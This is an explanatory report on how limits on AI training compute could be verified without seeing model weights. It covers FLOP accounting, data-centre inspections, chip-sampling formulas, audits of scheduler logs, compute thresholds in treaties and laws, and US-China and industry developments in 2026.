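# Verifying limits on AI training without access to model weights

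## What a limit on AI training is and what has to be checked

Verifying a limit on AI training means checking that a company or state has not trained AI models beyond an agreed amount. The limit may be set by a treaty between rival governments, a national law or a pact among companies. In each case, the party bound by the limit runs data centres that outsiders cannot see into, and it will not hand over the trained models they produce, which are computer files.

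Checks on AI training are usually compared to nuclear arms control. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early technical design for such checks, points out that the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how long they run and in what configuration. States still agreed in 1970 to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check how they used their centrifuges. AI chips pose a similar problem because the same machines can train both permitted and forbidden models.

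### Models, training and chips

A current AI model consists of numbers called weights, usually billions of them, and a fairly short program that combines the weights with an input to produce an output. Training is the computation that sets the weights. A training program feeds the model a batch of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), measures how far off the model's predictions are, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with new batches thousands or millions of times. Developers call the first long stage pre-training. In post-training, they adjust the weights further, for instance by reinforcing whatever led the model to solve a problem. Inference is the use of the model to produce outputs, and it does not change the weights.

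Both activities run on AI chips, processors that do enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which peaks at 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format. A large training run links thousands of such chips through a fast network for weeks or months, and this scale makes a limit checkable. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, gives the reasons: large computations need physical equipment that outsiders can detect and count, and a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Data and algorithms are much harder to control because anyone can copy them.

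People worry about dangerous models, and the amount of computation used in training is only a proxy for danger. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before the system exists, so they limit the computation used in training instead.

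### Two ways to count

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. One way to count starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × sustained speed per chip

Sustained speed is well below the peak on the data sheet, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The other way starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

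"Parameters" means weights. The factor of six is a rule of thumb. For each token, producing a prediction takes about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to change the weights takes about four more. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If a model uses only some of its weights on each token, only those count.

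A verifier would want both figures because they rest on different records. The hardware figure comes from chip inventories and usage logs, and the model figure comes from the developer's description of what it built. If the two differ widely, the operator would need to explain the gap. Crashed runs, abandoned experiments or chips running slower than planned could account for it, but so could an undisclosed second model.

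An H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so an operator could dispute which operations count as a full FLOP. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues use the higher of two counts: the 16-bit equivalent and the raw total in whatever format the operator used.

Now for an example with round numbers. Take a cap of 10^25 FLOP per training run, and chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's peak. Dividing the one by the other gives 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the cap equals about 289,000 chip-days, a chip-day being one chip working for one day. An operator with 100,000 chips reaches the cap in 2.9 days. With 10,000 chips it takes 29 days, with 1,000 chips 289 days, and with sixteen chips about fifty years. (This assumes that speed per chip holds up as the cluster grows. In practice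 very large clusters lose some of it to communication, so 2.9 days is on the optimistic side.)

### Why operators guard the weights, and what "no access" can mean

Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying for the training. Shavit adds that nobody can detect the copying, and that a copied model can run on consumer hardware. The weights may also have military value to a state. Training data and code are sensitive too, because they could help a rival build its own model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the research institute RAND, therefore covers only methods that could keep models, data and code confidential. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even a site's location or total computing capacity may reveal other strategic information.

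So verification has to work without access to the weights. But "no access" can mean three things, and a method that meets one definition may not meet another.

In the strictest sense of "without access to model weights", the verifier learns nothing about the model. It measures only external signs of the computation, such as the electricity the chips draw or the volume of data that passes between them. The UN board describes power meters and bandwidth monitors that could be added to existing hardware and would reveal any tampering. These devices cannot measure the content of the computation, which protects the operator very well but also means the verifier cannot tell from them which model the chips were working on.

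A looser sense allows the verifier to hold a commitment, which is a short cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of a file. The same file always gives the same hash, a change to a single weight gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the file. In Shavit's design, software built into each chip occasionally records the weights in the chip's memory. The operator keeps a full transcript of the training run, and the verifier receives hashes of both. This prevents the operator from substituting a more favorable record later. A hash shows only that a record has not changed since the commitment was made, so the verifier needs a further check to establish that the record was true in the first place.

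In the loosest sense, the real weights go into a sealed evaluation facility, an isolated computer site that releases only an agreed answer, such as "this run used less than 10^25 FLOP". Some recent chips already offer a version of this called confidential computing, in which both sides review the code, each supplies its secret input, and both see only the result. The UN board cautions that this protection would probably not hold against every state, so it also mentions neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together. The loosest sense is the riskiest of the three for the operator, because its real weights sit inside a machine that a rival helped set up.

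The MIRI draft meets none of these standards. Under its Article IV, an operator running a medium-sized training run must give the treaty's technical body copies of the model on request, including the final version. Inspectors may not carry storage devices out of the building, which helps a little. But a treaty that relies on this clause needs the kind of access that rival states are least likely to grant.

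### The operator, the verifier and the cheat who fears discovery

The operator, which much of the literature calls the "prover", owns or runs the chips and has to show that it complies. The verifier, which checks compliance, can be a domestic regulator, a rival state or an international body. A regulator can fine a company and order it to keep records, but a rival state has no such power and can inspect only because it accepts inspection in return. Shavit cites the START treaties on nuclear weapons as a precedent. Under them, Russia accepted random American inspections of its missiles in exchange for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

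Shavit assumes that the operator is a "covert adversary", which might gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. The verifier therefore only needs to make cheating likely to be detected, so it can check samples rather than everything. Suppose that a forbidden run used 1,000 of an operator's 100,000 declared chips and left a trace on each. A verifier who examines 300 chips at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one trace (1 − 0.99^300), which would deter most governments if exposure meant the end of the treaty.

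The assumption is probably reasonable for a state that values the agreement. It does not cover a state that decides to break out openly, which measurement would not stop. Scher and colleagues would respond to that case with sanctions and, as a last resort, more forceful disruption. An intermediate case is an operator who stops cooperating. Baker and colleagues suggest presuming that a refusal hides a violation, as nuclear inspectors do. An agreement could also make the refusal itself a breach.

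The verifier has to find out whether the declared chips do only what the operator says they do (correctness) and whether the operator has declared all the relevant chips (completeness). Baker and colleagues divide the problem similarly, into the compliance of declared computing and the absence of undeclared computing, but they count secret work at a known data centre as undeclared computing. Under the definitions used here, it is a failure of correctness.

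In the example, a site with 100,000 declared chips has 36.5 million chip-days a year, and a run that reaches the cap uses 289,000 of them, or 0.8%. A 1% error in the operator's accounts could therefore hide an entire forbidden run, so checking correctness requires very precise accounts. Completeness fails if the accounts omit a warehouse where 1,000 chips reach the cap in 289 days. Better accounts at the declared site would not reveal that warehouse, or capacity rented in a third country, which the UN board mentions as a way around the checks.

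Completeness can be checked only for training runs above a minimum size. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold when Shavit wrote, many without the security features that the design needs, and governments may never locate some of them. Nobody can verifiably detect a training run small enough to be done on these chips alone.

### Forms a limit can take

The strictest limit is a ban on all training. The verifier does not have to measure how much training took place, because any change to any model's weights is a violation. The difficulty is in defining training. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning (adapting an existing model with a little extra training). Under that definition, a hobbyist who adapts a small model at home would violate a total ban. Their draft treaty avoids this by exempting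 runs below 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could complete in about a week.

Most drafts cap the compute used in each training run. The verifier then has to measure the size of a run and decide where one run ends and another begins. Otherwise an operator could stop just under the cap, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, rename the model and continue training. A workable cap has to apply to the total compute that went into a given set of weights.

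A newer idea is to cap the share of computing that a company uses for development. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 66% of its computing to make its models more capable and has to cut this to 20%, with much of the difference going to customers. In the blog version, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI itself, by a year. This kind of cap slows development without limiting the size of any one model. Under the 20% cap, a company with 100,000 chips of the speed assumed above could still use 20,000 of them on a single run for a year, reaching about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, 25 times the cap of 10^25 FLOP in the earlier example. To check this kind of cap, a verifier has to sort workloads into "development" and "everything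 else", which requires judgement that counting operations does not.

Finally, an agreement can restrict certain chips to inference, so that they may run existing models and do nothing else. A ban on training would still allow a weather simulation on the same chips. An inference-only rule changes the burden of proof, because any workload that the verifier cannot recognise as inference is suspect. The verifier has to determine only whether there is a training run, not how large it is.

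### Thresholds in law and in draft treaties

Existing laws use compute thresholds to trigger reporting and safety duties, not to cap training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, gives 10^25 FLOP as the threshold at which the EU's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk". The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 and uses the same threshold to decide which developers must publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning towards the total, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by renaming a model and training it further.

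Proposed caps are lower, and they differ by up to a factor of 10,000. Miotti and Wasil (2023) drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, for which the 2025 review gives a figure of 10^21 FLOP. The review lists other proposals at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to give advance notice, open all code and data to supervised review, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. For models that existed before the treaty, further training above 10^23 FLOP would be banned. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP, and the weights of many were free to download. A treaty can't undo those downloads, but a limit on further training might stop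 people from improving the models much.

Converted at the speed in the example, the thresholds look like this:

| FLOP | Chip-days | Source | What happens above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 29 | Miotti and Wasil | Proposed ban |
| 10^22 | 290 | Scher and colleagues | Proposed approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 | 2,900 | Scher and colleagues | Proposed ban on further training of older models |
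| 10^24 | 29,000 | Scher and colleagues | Proposed ban on all runs |
| 10^25 | 289,000 | EU AI Act | Legal duties, no ban |
| 10^26 | 2.9 million | California's SB 53 | Legal duties, no ban |

A lower cap on training compute leaves a wider margin of safety but is harder to verify, because the verifier has to find much smaller clusters and shorter training runs. A thousand hidden chips need 289 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, 29 days to reach 10^24, and less than an hour to reach 10^21. Scher and colleagues would therefore require every cluster larger than sixteen H100s, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, to move into a declared facility.

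### Where the politics stood in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no public agreement in force caps a training run, either between states or between companies.

Presidents Trump and Xi ended a two-day summit in Washington in September without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026). The United States and China did set up a regular dialogue, which Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely. In the quoted passages, the governments commit to exchanging views and keeping the channel open.

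Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement would restrict how AI is used without limiting training.

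On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The agreement has four voluntary steps, including internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The one-page document includes no penalty for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026).

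Pressure for something firmer comes partly from inside the industry. In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Capability, however, is harder to measure than FLOP.

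Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every restriction on AI research, short of switching the chips off, requires someone to know what the chips are doing. This includes restrictions that aren't stated in terms of computing, because a company could otherwise move the forbidden work to chips that nobody was watching.

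## Inspecting a declared data centre

The simplest way to identify the chips at a declared site is to send people to look at them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that governments could set up a registry of AI chips in under a year and check it with site visits, but that chips that securely report their own location would take at least two years. They also argue that an operator who lets inspectors in can often make up for verification technology that doesn't exist yet. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of their work says that inspections could start almost immediately.

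*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of verification methods, also rates physical inspection as "currently deployable". It cites an auditing framework by Brundage and colleagues whose top level adds destructive tests on sample hardware and continuous monitoring designed to catch active deception. Rival states would probably want something close to that level, but Brundage and colleagues consider it not yet feasible.

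### The visit, step by step

The operator first declares the site and gives the inspectors a register of every AI chip, listing its model, serial number and position. The inspectors then compare the register with what is in the building.

Inspectors start by counting the servers. H100s usually come eight to a server, so the 100,000 chips in the running example fill 12,500 servers. They can count all of these and open a random sample to check for empty slots or weaker chips.

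Next, inspectors match serial numbers, which also shows that the operator has not resold the chips. A recent smuggling case suggests that stickers are poor evidence. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), prosecutors allege that three men diverted servers to China through a company in South-East Asia and staged thousands of non-working replicas in its warehouses to fool the manufacturer's auditors. Before a later inspection by the US Commerce Department, one of the men and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas. The allegations are unproven, but the trick is simple enough that inspectors should expect it. Manufacturers often burn a serial number into the chip, and Shavit notes that inspectors can read it electronically. A replica that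 doesn't switch on would fail that check, and a short test calculation would expose a weaker chip with a forged number.

The cabling shows which chips can work together. Chips that train a large model have to exchange data constantly, so inspectors trace which servers connect to which switches and how fast the links are. If the operator has declared many small, separate groups of chips for answering customers' questions, it would need to explain thick bundles of fibre between the groups. Technicians can re-cable a room between visits, though, and Shavit leaves open how an inspector could establish how the chips were connected at an earlier date.

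Inspectors can roughly check the chip count against the site's power and cooling capacity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts. According to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, a data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, or 140 megawatts here. If the transformers and cooling plant could handle 250 megawatts, the operator may be planning to expand, or there may be more servers behind a wall. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest checking data centres for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do when they compare a plant with its design.

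Before they leave, the inspectors fit seals and cameras. A seal is a tag or wire loop that breaks visibly when someone opens whatever it holds shut, such as a rack door or a server case. The cameras cover the aisles and exits. Data centres already have security cameras, but Baker and colleagues propose tamper-evident ones that inspectors would check on site, so the footage need not leave the building. Nuclear facilities hold more than 23,000 seals, according to Scher and colleagues, and a store of plutonium can stay shut for months. But in a large data centre, technicians replace faulty parts every day and each repair breaks a seal, so someone has to record every repair and keep the discarded chip for the next visit.

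Inspectors also examine randomly chosen chips. In Shavit's procedure, they confirm each chip's serial number, read its activity log, and look for signs of tampering with the logging. The last check has to be physical because someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its built-in security, but most known attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide. The inspectors can do this work in the building, or the operator can remove the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site. Shavit expects security-conscious operators to prefer the neutral site because it keeps foreign inspectors out of their data centres.

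Finally, inspectors must be able to return at short notice. A thousand chips fill 125 servers, which a crew could load onto a lorry or two overnight, so a few weeks' warning would let an operator restore a missing cluster in time for the count. Cameras and seals provide some monitoring between visits. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes further and requires continuous on-site verification of chip use. They point out that American slaughterhouses already work this way, where meat producers may not slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are present.

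### How many chips to examine

Nobody can take apart 100,000 chips every month. Shavit calculates how many a verifier has to sample, on the condition that each chip's firmware occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. A chip that took part in a forbidden run may then still carry evidence of it. The formula is:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (a·T·C)) · (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] · (Tm / T)

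| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | chips to examine in each monitoring period | to be found |
| p | chance of catching the run that the verifier wants | 0.9 |
| H | size of run, in FLOP, above which the rules apply | 10^25 |
| a | FLOP that one chip can do in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 |
| T | length of the forbidden run, in days | 30 |
| Tm | length of a monitoring period, in days | 30 |
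| C | chips that the operator owns | 100,000 |
| f | fingerprints that a chip records per day, on average | 0.1 |

A run of H FLOP that lasts T days needs at least H/(aT) chips, or about 3,860. Dividing this by C gives a 3.9% chance that a randomly chosen chip took part in the run. A chip that took part carries evidence only if it recorded a fingerprint. If chips record at random moments, once every ten days on average, the chance of at least one recording in 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 3.7% chance that a sampled chip carries evidence. The chance that s sampled chips all lack evidence is therefore about 0.963^s, which first falls below 10% at s = 62.

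So the verifier has to examine about 62 chips every 30 days, or 750 a year. The value of a is higher than the speed used in the running example because Shavit assumes that the cheater gets peak performance from every chip and therefore needs fewer of them. At the more realistic 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the run would occupy 9,600 chips, and a sample of 24 would be enough.

An operator might try to avoid detection by using fewer chips for longer. About 320 chips could finish the same run in 360 days, and each round of sampling would be much less likely to include one of them. But there would be twelve rounds during the run instead of one. The last factor in the formula, Tm/T, accounts for this, and the required sample rises only from 62 to 63.

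The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the cap. A fingerprint from the first 10^25 FLOP isn't evidence of a violation, because the operator could have stopped there. The run has to continue for another 10^25 FLOP to leave enough incriminating fingerprints for the calculation to hold. An operator who exceeds the cap by a fifth may well escape detection. Shavit doubts that this matters much, since extra compute brings diminishing returns. A verifier who disagrees can put half the cap into the formula, which raises the sample to 125 chips. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 instead gives a sample of 124. A lower cap also requires a larger sample. At 10^24 FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, the verifier needs 627 chips every 30 days.

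The formula doesn't account for tampering that an inspection can't detect. If the operator can switch off a chip's logging without leaving visible damage, every chip will pass, so a larger sample won't help.

### How many inspectors the world would need

Several operators could each lend a small share of their chips to one forbidden run, and a sample of any one operator's chips would probably miss it. Shavit proposes treating all the world's operators as a single operator that owns every chip.

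For a run of 10^25 FLOP, Shavit assumed a future world stock of 10 million chips, more than five times the 2022 stock, with each chip three times as fast as an H100. A 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end would require about 232,000 chip samples a year. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day, this would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had 280 inspectors in 2021.

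*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) estimates that the world's AI computing power in May 2026 was equivalent to about 20 million H100s. With that stock, the formula gives 153,000 samples a year and 153 inspectors. Shavit's number is higher because it assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, which is equivalent to 30 million H100s. The world may have reached that level by now. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, the stock would have passed 30 million H100s in the autumn of 2026, which would bring the number back to about 230 inspectors.

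This calculation depends on the total computing power, not the number of chips, as long as inspectors pick fast chips more often than slow ones. The total is an estimate. The high end of Epoch's range for an individual chip type is often twice the low end, and its figures leave out some smaller manufacturers.

A few hundred inspectors is a modest requirement for a treaty of this importance, but a real inspectorate would need more. The estimate covers only the people who examine sampled chips, not those who count servers, review camera footage and inspect repairs. It also depends heavily on the cap. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the May 2026 stock of chips would need about 1,500 inspectors.

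Travel should be manageable for the largest sites. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Visiting each site monthly would mean about 1,000 visits a year. The other 56% would be harder to inspect if it is spread over many smaller sites, and Scher and Thiergart suggest moving chips into fewer buildings for this reason. Companies could still own the chips and use them remotely.

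### What earlier inspectors measured

Arms-control inspectors have done similar work for decades, but they measured different things, and some of their methods carry over to chips better than others.

The START treaties limited missiles, bombers and warheads, so inspectors counted objects. Under New START, the last of these treaties, every missile had a unique identifier, and each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. An inspector could ask to see the front of a particular missile and count the warheads on it, while the host kept a cover over each warhead to hide its design. Inspectors could count chips by serial number in much the same way. START also let American inspectors stay permanently at the gates of a Russian missile plant at Votkinsk to check vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Gate checks would be less useful for chips because a chip fits in a rucksack. Inspections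 can also lapse. Those under New START stopped in 2020, during the pandemic, and had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.

Under nuclear safeguards, the IAEA keeps accounts of uranium and plutonium, and its inspectors weigh and analyse samples to check that the accounts are right. A plant can't use up plutonium without leaving a gap in the accounts. Inspectors also wipe surfaces for dust, and a few particles can show that a plant enriched uranium beyond the declared level, even long after it stopped. Chips carry no similar physical evidence of past computations, so an inspector can't distinguish a chip used last month for a forbidden training run from one used for weather forecasts unless there is a log of what the chip ran.

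The closest match to a data centre is probably a chemical factory that makes ordinary products but could also make ingredients for weapons. Chemical weapons inspectors watched the destruction of declared stockpiles, which ended in 2023, and still visit commercial plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state at short notice, but no member has ever done so. The right to inspect on suspicion may still deter cheating, but a state that uses it has to accuse another in public, which governments seem reluctant to do. Routine random visits to data centres would not require an accusation.

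The fourth precedent is a failed negotiation. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts how the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all nuclear tests in early 1963. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty and foreign access each government would tolerate, rather than a technical calculation. The two sides also had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that would have required such visits.

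Shavit's formula turns a chosen p into a number of chips, but negotiators still have to choose p, and they could argue about it for as long as they argued about three and seven. A government that accepts a one-in-ten chance of missing a violation needs 62 chips a month from the example site, and one that accepts one in a hundred needs twice as many.

### What inspectors may see, and whether they could spy

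Inspectors with enough access to find a forbidden cluster can also learn things unrelated to the treaty. Daley cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side can expose the other's weaknesses, which the first side could exploit in a later war. Knowing where a data centre's power lines and cooling plant are would help an attacker destroy it. An inspector might plant a listening device or copy a clever network design. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect governments' willingness to accept invasive checks to depend partly on how much they distrust each other and how dangerous they think AI is.

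Inspections usually protect a host's secrets through managed access, which the Chemical Weapons Convention describes in detail. The host has to let inspectors settle the question they came to settle, but may protect everything else. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to whether a banned chemical is present. It can also ask inspectors to choose a few buildings at random and stay out of the others.

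Inspectors would see the racks, serial numbers, cables, power supply and the chips they had picked. Screens, code, training data, storage drives, customer names and model weights would stay hidden. The network layout is harder to handle because it is a trade secret, but inspectors need to know it. A workable compromise might let them trace the cables between racks they choose without taking away a full wiring diagram.

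Scher and colleagues suggest that the most sensitive sites could rely more on automated equipment and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Daley imagines a jointly run office that compares records of chip use with chip inventories and asks for managed access only when something looks wrong. This would mean fewer visits, but an operator with well-forged records might never receive one, so some visits should probably be random.

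Sending chips to a neutral site answers much of the objection about spying, because inspectors can examine them without entering the data centre. But the 62 sampled chips would mostly sit in different servers, so the operator would have to ship about 62 servers, containing roughly 500 chips, every month. The operator might also worry that a server could come back with a spying device inside. If it reinstalled none of them, it would lose 6% of its servers a year. Someone would also still have to visit the data centre to count the servers and look for hidden rooms.

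Reciprocity also helps. Each side can spy a little on the other, and a host that covers too much equipment can expect its own inspectors to face the same concealment abroad. Reciprocity works best between states with similar amounts to hide. A country that is well ahead has more secrets to lose, and Daley adds that a country expecting a lasting lead may not want monitoring at all.

Daley's most worrying point is that managed access may protect less as AI improves. An analyst with better AI tools can infer more from the same photographs and power readings, so a detail that was harmless when the parties signed could become revealing a few years later. Negotiators would need a way to revise the list of what stays covered. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which explores how the two countries might cooperate on verification, concludes that finding mutually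 acceptable arrangements will take further research, testing, and talks with public authorities and industry.

### After the inspectors leave

A successful visit gives the verifier a reliable count of the chips, an upper limit on how much the site can compute, and a picture of how the chips are wired together. This is enough to completely enforce some rules, such as a limit on the size of a data centre or a ban on fast links between groups of chips, because inspectors can see a violation on the day they visit.

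A cap on training runs is harder to verify by inspection, because hardly anything in the room depends on what the chips computed last week. The site's 100,000 chips can complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 2.9 days, so they could finish ten in a row between monthly visits, with every chip in place and every seal unbroken. Wasil and colleagues note that inspectors will probably need chips with some form of activity log to detect unauthorised training.

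## Auditing a developer's compute records

Most large data centres already keep a log of past work. A program called a scheduler assigns jobs to chips and records who started each job, which chips ran it and for how long. An auditor can add up the work in these logs and compare the total with a limit without access to the weights. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount and allocation of computing among the things a verifier could check today or in the near future.

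The most detailed plan for such an audit is the "verified compute allocation disclosure", which Lifland proposed on 10 November 2026 as a first step towards slowing AI development. Dean and Larsen published a design for it a week later. A company would regularly report how it divides its computing between research, customers and other uses, and an outside auditor would check the report.

### From one job to a published total

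Dean and Larsen illustrate the log with a few invented entries. In one, a user called "mchen" runs a program named train.py on a dataset named web-mix-v9, using 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200s. The entry would also give the time window and link to any other jobs or AI agents that this job started. Entries for customer traffic list the customer's account key, the model, the number of tokens and whether the exchange later feeds into training. They also include the text of the exchange, unless the company has agreed by contract not to keep a copy.

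A GB200 can do more computation in an hour than an H100, so the company converts all chip time into H100-hours. If it counts one GB200 as 2.5 H100s, roughly the ratio of their peak speeds on 16-bit numbers, the job comes to 240,000 H100-hours, or 10,000 H100-days. At the speed assumed in the running example, that is about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3.5% of a cap of 10^25.

The choice of weight affects how much of a company's computing counts as research. If a company does its research on 50,000 GB200s and serves customers from 50,000 H100s, research takes 71% of its computing if each GB200 counts as 2.5 H100s, but 67% if each counts as 2. Dean and Larsen would therefore require companies to publish their conversion ratios. Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn more generally in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that such technical ambiguities create loopholes in laws that depend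 on compute thresholds.

Next, someone has to decide what the job was for. Dean and Larsen would have AI systems and human reviewers separate "capabilities" work, which helps make models more capable, from everything else. A job that improves both capabilities and safety counts as capabilities work. Training the next flagship model clearly falls in that category. But if mchen is testing whether a model becomes safer when virology papers are removed from its data, the label depends on whether the company also learned from the experiment how to build a better dataset. Dean and Larsen concede that capabilities work is hard to define crisply and that there are many edge cases.

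To check the labels, inspectors would have the company describe perhaps 30 projects not labelled as capabilities work, picked at random with odds proportional to the computing each used. If a tenth of the computing used by projects with those other labels was really for capabilities work, the sample would include at least one such project 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30). Whoever read the description would still have to recognise the project as capabilities work. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors could also start with the jobs that use the most computing.

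Lifland and colleagues propose requiring companies to publish the code and results of whatever they count as safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that labelled capabilities work as safety research would then pay for the computing and share the benefits with its competitors. The auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published the work, and could avoid most of the judgement about whether it was really safety research.

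The company then adds up the entries. A fleet equivalent to 100,000 H100s has 33.6 million H100-hours in two weeks, the reporting period that Dean and Larsen suggest, so mchen's job makes up 0.7% of one report. Their example of a full report looks like this, before and after a company moves computing away from capabilities work:

| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
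| Serving customers, with the results also used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The second row counts towards capabilities, which is how the totals come to 66% and 20%.

To check a cap on individual training runs, the auditor has to use the links between entries to find every job that contributed to one set of weights, then add up their compute. An operator could try to prevent this by splitting a run into many small jobs under different names, known as compute structuring. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, by Seferis and Fist, describes a possible detection method that uses only what cloud companies can realistically observe about their customers' jobs.

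### Reconciling the total with other records

The operator writes the log, so an auditor would want to compare it with figures that come from somewhere else.

The simplest check is to compare the compute records with the number of chips. In the example, logged jobs and idle time have to add up to 33.6 million H100-hours. If they total only 32 million, the company has to account for the equivalent of 4,800 chips over two weeks. The chip count itself should come from invoices, delivery records and the inspections described above, because outside estimates can be badly wrong. ServerNews' *Баланс не сходится* ("The balance doesn't add up", 2026) summarises a Guardian investigation of Microsoft. According to internal documents, the company had deployed 2.2 million AI chips, half as many as experts had forecast. An auditor who relied on the forecast would have overestimated the count by about two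 million chips.

Idle time deserves particular suspicion because a developer could use it to hide a training run. In the example, the 7% of chip time reported as idle comes to 98,000 chip-days every two weeks. Over three reports, that is enough to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP.

Electricity records help somewhat because an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one. At 140 megawatts, the example site would use 47 gigawatt-hours in two weeks with every chip at full power. If 7% of the chips really were idle, it would use at most 3.3 gigawatt-hours less. But busy chips also vary in how much power they draw, and cooling depends on the weather, so the auditor probably couldn't attribute a difference that small to idle chips. An auditor would notice from the electricity bill if the site had 50% more chips than declared, but not if the developer did one forbidden run, which needs only 0.8%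 of the site's annual computing.

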